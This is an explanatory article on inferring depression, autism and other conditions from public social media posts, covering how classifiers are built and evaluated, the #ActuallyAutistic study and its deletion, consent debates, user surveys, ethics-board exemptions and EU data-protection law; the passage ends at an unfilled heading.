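# Inferring mental-health conditions from public posts: consent, unverified diagnosis labels and their consequences

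## How public posts are turned into a mental-health label

Mental-health inference from social media uses software to estimate, from people's public posts, whether they have depression or another psychiatric condition. The software draws on ordinary data such as tweets, Reddit comments, the hour at which someone writes and how often they reply to others. A classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to tell one group of users from another, then labels each user as having or lacking the condition. Researchers built the first depression classifiers in 2013, and social media platforms now run similar systems on their own users. Usually nobody asks the users for permission, and no clinician examines them to check the label.

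### One account, from collection to label

Ruth, an invented Reddit user, writes under a pseudonym. In three years she has posted about 900 comments. Most are about football and her vegetable plot, but a few dozen, posted late at night, are about not sleeping. In one comment she writes, "I was diagnosed with depression last spring."

A research team starts by downloading millions of public comments, including Ruth's. The team then needs examples of users who have depression. *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* (Owen, Lynham and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, lists medical records, questionnaires and users' statements about themselves as sources. The statements are the easiest to collect. The team searches for "I was diagnosed with", finds Ruth's comment and labels her as depressed, without checking whether what she wrote is true or still current.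 Her self-reported diagnosis is used as a proxy signal, meaning online behaviour that stands in for a clinical diagnosis.

The team also needs a control group to compare her with. It picks users who have never posted such a sentence and treats them as free of depression. Some of them will be depressed and silent about it, a problem researchers call contamination.

Before training, the team deletes Ruth's giveaway comment, because otherwise the classifier would only learn to find that phrase. The team then turns each account into numbers. In *Predicting Depression via Social Media* (2013), De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues used 188 numbers per person, including the rate of first-person pronouns, the amount of negative emotion, and an "insomnia index" that compares posts made between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. with daytime posts. A training algorithm adjusts the weight of each number in a formula until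 the formula separates the two groups as well as it can.

The team keeps some accounts, including Ruth's, out of training so that it can test the classifier on them. The classifier gives Ruth a score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is above the team's threshold of 0.5, so the output is "depressed". This counts as a success because it matches her label in the dataset, although that label is based on Ruth's own sentence and not on a clinician's finding.

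So far the label is stored in a research file, but the finished classifier works on any account with enough text. That includes the account of Ruth's brother, who has never mentioned his health online and had no part in the study. The University of Bristol's *The Data Hazards of mental health prediction* lists this among the dangers of its own project and identifies the labelled people's lack of consent as a hazard.

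### Diagnosis, questionnaire and timeline

There is no laboratory test for depression. A clinician compares the patient's account, reports from relatives or friends, and the results of a mental status examination (a structured observation of the patient's appearance, speech, mood and thinking) with fixed criteria. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, lists nine symptoms of major depression. A diagnosis requires at least five of them during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest, and the symptoms must cause real distress or interfere with daily life. The clinician must also rule out other explanations, such as a drug, a physical illness or bipolar disorder.

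The CES-D, the screening questionnaire that De Choudhury and her co-authors used, has 20 statements such as "I had crying spells". Respondents say how often each was true in the past week, and their answers add up to a score between 0 and 60. A high score identifies someone who may need assessment. It cannot establish a diagnosis, if only because the questionnaire covers one week when the diagnostic criteria require two, and because a form offers no way to follow up an odd answer.

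Researchers also choose what counts as a "high" score. A common cut-off for the CES-D is 16, but it flags many people who are not depressed, so De Choudhury and colleagues used 22 and classified 171 users as depressed. In a companion paper the same year, *Social Media as a Measurement Tool of Depression in Populations*, De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz (2013) drew on the same survey of 1,583 people but selected users slightly differently. They required a score of 30 and classified 117 users as depressed.

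A timeline gives less information than an interview or a form in some respects. In-Mind's *Diagnosed by AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, notes that a therapist takes life history and body language into account, and that people differ greatly in what they disclose online. Ruth may never mention her appetite because it is normal, or because she does not discuss food with strangers, whereas a clinician would ask about it. But her comments are three years of dated, unprompted writing, some of it from before she fell ill, and neither an interview nor a form can recover that without relying on her memory.

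### Counting right and wrong labels

Suppose a classifier labels 100 users, and suppose that somebody knows for certain which of them have depression.

| | Has depression | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Ten of the 100 people have the condition, so its prevalence is 10%. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags, here 7 of 10, or 70%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 72 of 90, or 80%. Positive predictive value, or precision in machine-learning papers, is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 7 of 25, or 28%. A person who has just received a label will care most about positive predictive value, which can be low even when sensitivity and specificity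 are fairly high.

All three depend on the threshold, but AUC ("area under the curve") does not. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person labelled as having the condition than to a randomly chosen control. The table contains 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one labelled person and one control. If the classifier scores the labelled person higher in 720 of them, the AUC is 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

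Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 79% in the table. This measure can mislead, because a program that flagged nobody would reach 90%. De Choudhury and colleagues reported accuracy of about 70% and noted that calling every user healthy would have scored 64%. Their precision was 0.74 and their recall 0.63, so the classifier missed more than a third of the users with high questionnaire scores. In that study, as in nearly all others, nobody knew for certain who was ill. The columns of a real table therefore hold the dataset's labels, and the measures show how well the classifier agrees with those labels.

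### From trained classifiers to prompts

People read online writing for signs of mental illness before software did. Owen and colleagues recount that psychiatrists were following a Norwegian health forum in 1999. The 2013 classifiers automated the reading, but researchers still recruited the subjects in a traditional way. They paid 1,583 crowdworkers 90 cents each to fill in questionnaires, and 637 of them agreed to share a Twitter username. After the researchers checked for careless answers and limited the date of onset, 476 people remained for the classifier that labeled individuals.

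Studies that need volunteers stay small, so from 2014 researchers turned to self-reported diagnoses. A 2017 Reddit dataset contained 9,210 users who had stated a diagnosis of depression and 107,274 controls. Another, from 2018, covered nine conditions and had 335,952 controls. This approach gave researchers much more data, but they no longer gave people a questionnaire or obtained their agreement.

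Methods also changed, from hand-picked measures such as the insomnia index to neural networks trained first on large amounts of general text and then on labelled posts. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026), a review, describes the latest step, zero-shot use, in which the operator gives a general-purpose language model the posts and a written instruction, with no labelled examples. Someone who wants a label for Ruth, accurate or not, no longer has to assemble a dataset, find controls or train a model.

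*From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (Manduru and Domeniconi, November 2026) uses an off-the-shelf model to infer how Reddit users would answer the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire with 21 items, each scored from 0 to 3. The model first searches a user's history for short first-person passages that express one of the 21 symptoms, and the program discards any passage that does not occur word for word in the original post. A second step removes repetition, because the model gave higher severity scores when it received more passages, even though the number of matching passages had almost no correlation with the severity that users themselves reported. The model then judges whether the remaining passages really describe the user, because of errors such as treating "they get really violent" as evidence of the user's own agitation when the post was about children at a clinic where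 the user worked. Finally, the model chooses a score.

The test data came from 169 users who had filled in the questionnaire. The search found no supporting passage for about a third of their answers, and the main evaluation leaves those out. The model's score exactly matched the user's in 34 to 36% of the remaining cases, while picking at random among the four scores would give 25%. Manduru and Domeniconi state that even the users' own answers "do not constitute clinical diagnoses", and that nobody should base high-stakes decisions on the predictions.

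### Who makes these inferences, and what for

Most published work comes from universities and company research laboratories, including Microsoft's, which produced the 2013 classifiers. Platforms are in a stronger position because they hold the posts and can act on them. *Disordering Datasets* (Mathur, Lustig and Kaziunas, 2022) describes platforms that run algorithms over users' posts to detect language suggesting suicidal thoughts, and others that build self-assessment questionnaires into their search pages. Advertisers' interest in mood is older. *Algorithms, Social Media and Mental Health*, from SCL, a British society for technology law, notes that companies have long tracked emotional states because these affect how consumers respond to products. An employer or insurer could also run a classifier over an applicant's timeline. *A computational linguistic study of personal recovery in bipolar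 disorder* (2019) leaves out any method for classifying people because insurers might use it this way. The best-documented government interest is in public health.

Researchers most often say they hope to reach people who are ill and untreated. De Choudhury (2025) writes in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* that most of the millions of Americans who meet the criteria for a mental illness get too little treatment or none, and that Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than others to get therapy. Earlier detection might help people get treatment sooner. In 2013 she and her co-authors imagined software that would warn only the user of a coming episode and suggest where to find help.

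A lack of detection may not be what keeps people from getting treatment. Sarah Knowles, a health researcher at the University of York, told The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, that many people who already seek help struggle to get it. If she is right, a classifier that finds more people who need help will lengthen the queue unless funding for treatment also increases. This objection is weaker against tools that help decide where treatment should go, which don't need to label Ruth.

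### Estimates about populations, labels on people

The same classifier can estimate how common depression is in a state, or whether it is rising, and can also label the owner of an identifiable account as having depression. These two uses differ greatly in how much error is acceptable.

In the table above, the classifier flags 25 users, though only 10 are ill. This count can be corrected if the classifier's error rates are known. Subtracting the false-positive rate (the share of healthy users flagged, 0.20) from the share of all users flagged (0.25), then dividing by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate (0.70 − 0.20), gives the true prevalence, 0.10. The correction doesn't help the 18 people flagged in error, because it can't distinguish them from the seven flagged correctly.

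The correction works only if the classifier's error rates are the same in every group, and they may not be. De Choudhury and colleagues trained a classifier on single posts and used it to build a daily index, the standardised number of depressive posts minus the standardised number of ordinary ones. Across US states, the index, based on tweets from 2010, had a correlation of 0.51 with depression rates from an official 2008 survey, so it accounted for about a quarter of the variation between states. By the same index, depression was 1.5 times as common in women as in men, compared with an accepted figure of 1.3. The researchers suspected that women express more negative emotion in general and that the classifier was misclassifying some of it as depression.

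In later work, De Choudhury and others, working with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, combined social media and search data with health-service, economic and weather records to estimate the number of suicides each week, without labelling any individual. Official figures are published one to two years late. The error in their estimate of the annual total was less than a tenth of that of a forecast based only on past suicides.

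The line between studying populations and labeling individuals is less clear in projects that begin with single posts. The 2013 population study presents its focus on posts rather than people as a privacy protection, but it also defines a version of its index for one user on one day, which it needed to compare men and women. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) reports results for groups, but to get them, the researchers ran a small language model on their own hardware to classify about 215,000 tweets one at a time by whether the person tweeting was describing their own symptom. Such a study stays at the population level because the researchers choose to add up the classifications and not look at them account by account.

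Most of the ethical argument is about labels on individuals. In *A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019), Chancellor, Birnbaum and colleagues sorted it into three areas, and later writers still use their scheme. The first is the gap between ethics committees and the people whose posts are studied, who may not know they are part of a study. The second is method, including whether the label captures the illness it names (construct validity), whether the data are biased, whether anyone can interpret the output, and how to keep the data private. The third is how the predictions affect groups such as patients, clinicians and the platforms that might intervene. Chancellor and colleagues asked researchers to involve those groups in the design, disclose their methods in full, and treat ethics as more than a committee's approval. In 2023, Ajmani,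 Chancellor and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Review of Ethics Disclosures in Predictive Mental Health Research* that the field had still not settled on standard practices.

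## Deciding whether posts may be used without the users' consent

Before downloading users' posts, a research team has to decide whether to ask for their consent. Few teams ask, and many ethicists accept their reasons for not doing so. In *Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media*, Ford, Shepherd and colleagues (2021) reviewed 47 articles, guidelines and studies of users' views. They found that commentators generally accept the use of public posts without consent or formal ethical approval, provided that the users stay anonymous.

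### The case for not asking

Ruth wrote her comment on a public page, where a researcher can read it without contacting her. Because text mining, unlike an interview or a drug trial, involves no contact with the people studied, researchers tend to assume that it carries little ethical risk, and it has a reputation as a safe subject for student projects.

Asking users for consent is also hard when there are so many of them. Jaiswal and Washington (2024) collected tweets from 188,596 accounts for *Using #ActuallyAutistic on Twitter for Precision Diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Disorder*. Some owners of such accounts will have stopped logging in, and a stranger's request for access to their posts would look like spam to many of the rest. Writing only to the users the researchers had labelled as having a condition would be worse, because the message itself would reveal the label.

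Supporters also say the research might help people who get no treatment and include people whom other studies miss. In ARDC's *Social Media Analysis Reveals That Most People Have No Idea*, an article from an Australian research-data organisation, autism researchers argue that public posts may include autistic people who prefer to communicate online and would never volunteer for a study. These people also choose their own topics, whereas a questionnaire covers only what its designers thought to ask.

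The argument for using Ruth's comments without her consent depends on their being public. It isn't enough that the research is useful and that people are hard to reach for consent. Both are also true of research on former patients' hospital records, but nobody concludes that a researcher may copy those records.

### What "public" covers

The best-known reply is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity. It holds that people who share information rely on the norms of the setting in which they share it. Whether passing the information on fits those norms depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. A patient who tells a doctor about heavy drinking has no complaint if the doctor tells a nurse, but has a serious one if the doctor tells the patient's employer, even though the information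 is the same.

Ruth wrote her comment for people who might reply or scroll past. A research team that copies it, stores it with 900 others and uses the collection to train a classifier changes who receives the comment and on what terms. On Nissenbaum's view, this change needs a justification even though Ruth's page was open to everyone. A new use can still be acceptable if it serves people better than the old norms did, but whoever introduces it has to show that it does.

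A teaching case from the University of Groningen, *Researcher: Opt Out Oversight*, applies the theory to a project meant to help people with speech disorders. A researcher has spent two years training a speech model on public YouTube videos, and then realises that several people in them never imagined such a use. Deleting their data would mean losing two years of work and the project's funding. Keeping the data may be legal, but the researcher feels that it violates contextual integrity.

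Researchers sometimes justify using posts without consent by saying that the data were "already public". In 2008 a team released four years of data from the Facebook accounts of an entire cohort of students at an unnamed university, which others soon identified. Michael Zimmer, a scholar of information ethics, examined the team's use of this defence in 2010. The team had collected the profiles through research assistants from the same university, so some of the data may have been visible to fellow students but not to the public.

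Contextual integrity has a weakness when applied to open forums, where norms are unsettled. Journalists and historians quote public posts, and if enough researchers scrape Reddit, users may come to expect it. Scraping would then be acceptable under the theory because it had become common.

Another reply, which doesn't depend on anyone's expectations, is that publishing posts doesn't make public what a classifier infers from them. Ruth's brother has published comments about football, some of them at three in the morning. If the classifier scores him at 0.71 and outputs "depressed", it has produced a statement about his health that he never published and may not know to be true. As the University of Bristol team points out, this could harm him whether or not the label is right. The argument is weaker for Ruth, whose label repeats her own sentence, so it is a stronger objection to using a classifier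 on new people than to collecting self-reported diagnoses to train one.

People draw conclusions about each other from posts all the time without asking permission. A friend who worries about someone's posts knows that person, can call them and will probably tell no one, whereas a classifier can process a million accounts and its operator can store or sell the results.

A 2021 debate in the *American Journal of Bioethics* discussed depression detectors of this kind. Medical ethics usually starts from a patient who has gone to a doctor and can accept or refuse what is offered. A detector flags people before they have contacted a health service, so the lead article proposed a wider idea, "health-related digital autonomy". Respondents asked whether this demanded too much, raised concerns about consent fatigue, and argued that preventing suicide requires weighing people's welfare alongside their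 autonomy. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm wrote there about a right to contest such profiles.

Ploug later went further than Holm. In *People Should Have a Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling*, he defends a right that would bar AI from profiling people from public data without their consent. Holm objects that people sometimes have reason to prefer social control based on accurate predictions, and that a waivable right burdens people with deciding whether to waive it. Ploug rejects both points. Holm's second objection counts against asking people repeatedly, as cookie notices do, but it doesn't show that profiling should go ahead without asking them at all.

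### The #ActuallyAutistic study

Autistic activists created the hashtag #ActuallyAutistic on the blogging site Tumblr in 2011. According to *I Am ActuallyAutistic*, they wanted their own space because non-autistic people were using the general autism tag to spread arguments that demeaned or erased them. By 2012 they had taken the hashtag to Twitter, where they could reach a wider audience and the public figures who talked about autism. These users wanted strangers to read their posts, which makes the hashtag a very clear case for the public-data argument. But they wanted those strangers to learn their view of autism, including their view of research. Guberman (2023), in *ActuallyAutistic Twitter as a Site for Epistemic Resistance and Crip Futurity*, used the hashtag to study autistic people's concerns about autism research and how these differed from researchers' own.

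Three months after Guberman's paper appeared, Jaiswal and Washington, computer scientists at the University of Hawaii, posted a preprint about a classifier trained on tweets from the same community. They searched for English tweets with the hashtag from 2014 to 2022, kept the users who had words such as "autistic" in their profiles or usernames, and downloaded those users' timelines. This gave them 3.1 million tweets from 17,323 people. For a control group, they collected 3.4 million tweets from 171,273 accounts without such signs. After deleting giveaway words, they trained a neural network on each user's combined tweets, and it reached an AUC of 0.78.

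The team asked none of the users for consent. The university's ethics board approved the study through an expedited procedure, and its data-governance office exempted the project from further review because the data were public. The team also took posts from controls, who had not joined any conversation about autism. There were about ten times as many controls as autistic users, but most discussion of the case concerns the autistic users.

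The paper came out in February 2024. On 17 July, the researchers and three further authors published a correction, *Addendum* (Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues, 2024). They reported that they had deleted the dataset and the models, and they now called the lack of consent the study's primary limitation. They warned that insurers, employers, universities and governments could misuse such a model. They also restated that the model predicted use of the hashtag, "an imperfect proxy for self-reported autism". They recommended that researchers pause before doing more work on predicting autism from social media, and suggested that they meanwhile look for ways to obtain consent on a large scale and survey autistic people about whether such analysis would be useful.

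The authors explained their change of mind in a commentary published the same day, *Ethics of the Use of Social Media as Training Data*, attributing it to their own reflections and "the evolving discussions around AI ethics". They did not say what prompted the rethinking, and they mentioned no complaint from autistic users or request from the journal or the university. They had submitted the commentary in April, less than ten weeks after the paper appeared.

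According to the addendum, the authors never shared the dataset with anyone else. But in the preprint, *#ActuallyAutistic Twitter dataset for precision diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Disorder (ASD)* (2023), Jaiswal and Washington announced its public release, linked to an online repository and proposed using the data in hackathons. Neither the addendum nor the commentary explains the discrepancy. If anyone downloaded the data through the link, they may still have it, even though the authors deleted their own copy. The preprint also quotes a tweet from the autism group word for word, and searching for that text could reveal who wrote it.

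The commentary offers the deletion as a template for other researchers. Deletion prevents the original model from reaching an insurer, but it cannot give the users the choice they missed, and the published paper still describes the method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Research also continued despite the call for a pause. In 2025, *Diagnosing autism spectrum disorders using a double deep Q-Network framework* described several neural networks trained to recognise autism from a set of 330 tweets.

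### What users say

In the addendum, Jaiswal and colleagues cite the most reassuring figure in this literature, Williams and colleagues' finding that 84% of respondents were "not at all" or only slightly concerned about universities using their Twitter posts for research. Jaiswal and colleagues draw attention to the remaining 16%. If that share held among the accounts in their own study, about 30,000 of the owners would have been more than slightly concerned. The survey question was also about university research in general, and someone who doesn't mind a study of election tweets may well mind one that infers a diagnosis.

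For *Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring*, Mikal, Hurst and Conway (2016) held five two-hour focus groups in the western United States in 2015. The 26 participants used Twitter, had an average age of 27, and mostly came through Reddit. Sixteen reported that a professional had diagnosed them with depression. Most accepted the use of tweets to track depression across a population, as long as researchers combined the data and removed names. Many thought that people who post publicly and leave their privacy settings alone have in effect agreed to this use.

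The conversations also showed that some participants knew little about what they were agreeing to. Some thought that deleting old tweets removed them permanently, or that nobody could scroll back far enough to find them. Others took few precautions because they had few followers. Such beliefs weaken any consent inferred from the fact that they posted publicly. Mikal and colleagues suspected that people who knew less about the internet were the most likely to give this consent unknowingly, and might therefore be overrepresented in the data.

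Participants were more divided about identifying individuals. Some feared stigma, and one woman with a history of depression said a message from an algorithm might make her feel "even more low". Others thought identification could help people whose friends ignored the signs. The groups mostly liked the idea of a psychiatrist following a patient's mood through tweets between appointments, provided the patient had explicitly consented.

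Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019), in *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, asked 183 social media users in the United Kingdom about a more intrusive proposal, software that would look for signs of depression in Facebook posts so that users could receive information about services. Their online survey ran from February to October 2018. They advertised it partly through mental-health charities, which helps to explain why 62% of respondents had at some time had depressive symptoms serious enough to make them think about seeking help, though not necessarily a diagnosis. The survey asked respondents to assume that the software worked well. Sixty per cent of those who answered supported the idea, but only 44% would consent to the analysis of their own posts, and 15% would be comfortable if it happened without their explicit consent.

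The same people gave answers about the same software ranging from 60% to 15%, depending on whose posts were involved and whether anyone would ask first, so studies with different questions would be expected to disagree. Mikal's groups discussed combined statistics from Twitter, which they regarded as a public place. Ford's respondents judged a system that would single them out on Facebook, where three-quarters of them shared their state of mind with friends only. News also broke during the survey that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data. These results fit contextual integrity quite well, since people seem to judge a particular recipient and purpose rather than hold a fixed view on "using public posts".

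These studies are small, and none of their samples represents social media users as a whole. The 2021 review by Ford and colleagues found only four qualitative studies of users' views on health research, with 232 participants in total. In one, users of a British diabetes forum accepted research on combined data but disagreed about research on individuals. In another, Australians aged 13 and 14 were open to the research if they could consent and the researchers kept their data confidential. The evidence is also old, and none of these participants was thinking about labels from general-purpose language models.

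### Why ethics boards let these studies through

An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, protects "human subjects". Under US federal rules, a person becomes a human subject when a researcher interacts with them or uses private information that identifies them. A researcher who downloads public comments does neither, so many boards conclude that the study has no human subjects. The rules also exempt secondary research on identifiable information that is publicly available. Other studies get an expedited review, in which one or a few members approve low-risk work without a full board meeting, as happened in Hawaii.

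*Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums* (Aladağ, Özgür and colleagues, 2026) draws on 75,985 Reddit posts. Two psychiatrists labelled 966 of them. The ethics board of Boğaziçi University in Istanbul exempted the study and waived consent because the posts were public. The researchers kept no usernames and paraphrased the posts they gave as examples. They also acknowledged that the users had not agreed to this use of their posts and might not expect it.

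In one label, a psychiatrist wrote that a post's author "may exhibit underlying pathological grandiosity markers" although the post itself contained none. That suspicion was not public, even though the post was. An exemption that depends on whether the posts are public does not account for what researchers infer from them.

Boards also concentrate on risks to the people in the dataset. The US rules tell them not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, so the later use of a classifier on Ruth's brother is largely outside their remit. Some boards have reported feeling ill-equipped to keep up with the technology, according to the 2021 review, and computer scientists often have less training in research ethics than medical researchers. An exemption from board supervision does not show that a project treats people fairly, and in their commentary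 Jaiswal and colleagues warn that even full approval does not make a study ethical.

### What a project can do instead

A team that doesn't want to rely on the word "public" has several options, which it can combine.

| Option | What users can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | Agree or refuse before collection | A smaller sample that differs from the people who refused |
| Data donation | Hand over their own posts for a study | Slow recruitment from a particular group |
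| Opt-out | Withdraw after an announcement | Includes people who never saw the announcement |
| Notice | Learn about the study and object | Some users may change what they post |
| Consultation | Influence or stop the project as a group | Time, money and doubt about who speaks for whom |
| Justified waiver | Nothing | The team must defend its decision and limit its methods |

**Individual consent** gives Ruth the most control, but it shrinks the study. In De Choudhury's 2013 survey, only 40% of respondents shared a Twitter username. Those who agree may also differ from those who refuse. In Ford and colleagues' survey, 70% of respondents aged 16 to 24 would consent to analysis of their posts, against 32% of those aged 35 to 44. Among people with a history of depression, 41% would consent, against 53% of the rest. That last difference was not statistically significant, but a difference of that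 size would bias the sample. If 200 of 1,000 users had a history of depression, 82 of them and about 420 of the others would join at those rates, and the share with a history of depression would fall from 20% to 16%.

Scraping doesn't solve this problem, because it selects for people who are willing to post. Of the 44 people in Ford's survey who answered a question about posting when their mood was very low, three-quarters said they posted less than usual. Jaiswal and Washington acknowledged in their preprint that English-speaking, younger and better-off users were probably overrepresented in their data. A team that invites people at least knows how many refused and may be able to compare them with those who agreed, whereas a team that scrapes has no list of the people who didn't post.

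In a **data donation**, people give researchers a copy of their own posts or permission to collect them. The University of Bristol works with members of a study that has followed families in and around the city since the early 1990s. Some members agreed to let researchers use their tweets, which the team can link to mental-health questionnaires that the same people have filled in for years, so it doesn't have to assume that someone who uses sad words is sad. Few other projects have had decades to earn participants' goodwill, and this one has few participants from ethnic minorities or from outside Bristol. The donors' consent also doesn't cover the other people whom the finished classifier might label.

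**Notice and opt-out** take less work, and either would improve on usual practice. *Studies of Depression and Anxiety Using Reddit as a Data Source*, a review, describes researchers collecting posts unobtrusively and publishing papers that leave no trace in the forums where the posts came from. A team could announce its plans in Ruth's forum, with the moderators' agreement, and give people a date by which to withdraw. After training, the team can still delete a user's posts, but it may have to retrain the model to remove their influence. Silence is weak evidence of agreement, because many people will never see the announcement. A clause in the platform's terms is even weaker evidence, and one of Mikal and colleagues' participants called such terms "a wall of text that no one ever reads". An announcement may also make people guarded in a forum that they rely on for support.

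**Consultation** lets a team seek a community's agreement to build a model meant to serve it. In their commentary, Jaiswal and colleagues distinguish this from agreement to use one person's data. The Bristol team held workshops over 18 months with people from different disciplines and with different relationships to the research. To reduce the risks, the team chose to predict a position on a scale instead of the presence of an illness, and proposed sharing its models only with verified researchers. It also suggested building models that need some information only the user can supply, so that they would not work on anyone who had not agreed, including Ruth's brother, whom a form signed by Ruth could not protect in this way.

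Consultation takes months and is only meaningful if the group can refuse. It is easier with some groups than others. The people who used #ActuallyAutistic had already organised and published their views on research. People with depression have charities and forums, but many belong to neither, and a forum's moderators can't consent on behalf of its members.

A **justified waiver** lets the team go ahead without asking users, as most teams do now, but requires it to explain why it can't obtain consent, why donated data would not answer its question, how it will keep risks to users low and what it will do with the model afterwards. The case for a waiver can be good when a study combines posts to estimate a state's depression rate and then deletes them, which is close to what Mikal's participants were willing to accept. The case is much weaker for a classifier that its makers intend to release.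 The makers may be right that they could never have contacted 188,596 people, but whoever runs the classifier on Ruth's brother has his account name and could ask him first.

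## What the law and platform rules allow

A company that labels someone living in the European Union as depressed needs a legal ground, even if it has read only that person's public posts. In much of the United States, it may not need one. The rules depend on where the labelled people live, who applies the labels and what happens to the labels afterwards. A team that collects posts from an open platform will usually have people from several countries in its data.

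### When a label counts as health data

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers any information about an identifiable person, which includes most pseudonymous accounts. It also applies to organisations outside the EU if they monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Anyone who uses personal data needs one of six legal bases in Article 6, such as consent, a public task or a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not override. Article 9 also forbids the use of sensitive data, including data about physical or mental health, unless one of ten exceptions applies.

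The word "depressed" attached to an account is plainly information about mental health. It is less clear whether the law treats data from which somebody could infer a condition the same way. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that put declarations of private interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A partner's name can reveal sexual orientation, which Article 9 also protects. The Court held that the article covers data that reveal such facts "following an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing" (quoted in the law firm Matheson's note *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*). Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* points out that the same reasoning applies to health status.

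In October 2024, the Court went further and ruled that customers' orders from a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon were health data, even when the medicines needed no prescription. According to Mondaq's *May you inadvertently be processing special category data*, it doesn't matter whether the information is correct, whether it concerns the buyer or someone else, or whether the seller meant to collect health data. A diagnosis label therefore counts as health data even if it is wrong.

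These rulings leave unclear how broadly health data is defined. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* concludes from them that data can "reveal" a condition without disclosing it explicitly. If data counts whenever someone could deduce a condition from it, the football comments that Ruth's brother posts at three in the morning are health data even before anyone analyses them, and so is almost every archive of social media posts. The UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has a narrower test. Its regulator considers how certain an inference is, and whether the organisation intends to draw it or to treat people differently because of it.

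This dispute matters to someone who archives tweets to study elections, but it is little help to a team building a depression classifier, because that team intends to infer a mental-health condition. SCL reached the same conclusion in 2016, before the GDPR applied. It argued that ordinary posts become sensitive data once someone processes them to draw conclusions about a person's mental health, "however preliminary".

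### What a person has "manifestly made public"

One exception in Article 9 covers data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public". In its consultation draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national regulators, accepts that researchers can sometimes use this exception for social media data.

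The Court of Justice interpreted the exception strictly in 2023, in a case about Facebook's collection of data on its users' activity on other websites and apps. Merely visiting a site on a sensitive subject does not make the visit public. Users who enter information or press a "Like" button there make those data public only if they have explicitly chosen beforehand, "with full knowledge of the facts", to show them to an unlimited number of people. The ruling's text appears on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' page *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023).

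Ruth's sentence about her diagnosis probably passes this test, since she wrote it herself on a page anyone can open. A post in a closed group would fail. So would a friend's public comment about Ruth's illness, because the exception covers only what the person concerned has published. "Full knowledge of the facts" might also exclude some people who did post openly, such as the focus-group participants who believed nobody could scroll back to their old tweets.

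The exception looks much weaker for Ruth's brother, who never published what the classifier infers about him. In its 2020 guidelines on targeting social media users, the EDPB listed as one factor in applying the exception whether the person published the sensitive data or someone else inferred it. SCL draws a similar line between kinds of evidence. Someone who regularly complains online about going to work can hardly deny having revealed something about their state of mind, but it is much harder to argue that people deliberately revealed what a model finds in the timing of their posts, the number of their contacts or the colour filters on their photographs.

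Stating something publicly about oneself does not give companies the right to use all other data on the same subject. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned at a public panel discussion that he was gay. In October 2024 the Court of Justice held that this did not entitle Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation, gathered outside its platform, to show him personalised advertising. By analogy, Ruth's one sentence would not entitle a company to search her other data for signs of how ill she is.

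Neither judgment concerned a diagnosis inferred entirely from posts that the user had chosen to publish, so a company could still argue that it only read what any visitor could. But the GDPR's exemption for personal activity covers someone reading a friend's posts, not a company scoring a million accounts. The Article 9 exception also lifts only that article's ban, so the company would still need a legal basis under Article 6. If it relied on a legitimate interest, the 2023 ruling would require it to tell users what that interest was and to use no more data than strictly necessary.

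### The reform under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. A leaked draft would have limited the sensitive categories to data that directly reveal something about a person, which would have undone much of the Court's case law on inference. The Commission dropped that change before publication, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (Newman, 2025) reports that Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, was "quite relieved".

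The proposal also contains an exception for sensitive data in AI development. The draft that member states' governments were working from in June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), limited this exception to "incidental and residual" data. It would cover a developer who took effective steps to keep health data out and removed any that turned up. A team that searches for "I was diagnosed with depression" is collecting health data deliberately, so the exception would not apply.

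The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, objected to another part of the text, arguing in *AI* (2026) that companies could use almost any personal data "in the context of AI", including old social media posts, because the law would presume that they had a legitimate interest. The June draft was more cautious, allowing companies to rely on a legitimate interest "where appropriate" and only if they met all the usual conditions.

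Even on noyb's reading, a legitimate interest is a legal basis under Article 6 and does not by itself lift the ban on using health data. Nothing has changed yet. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that.

### What researchers may do that others may not

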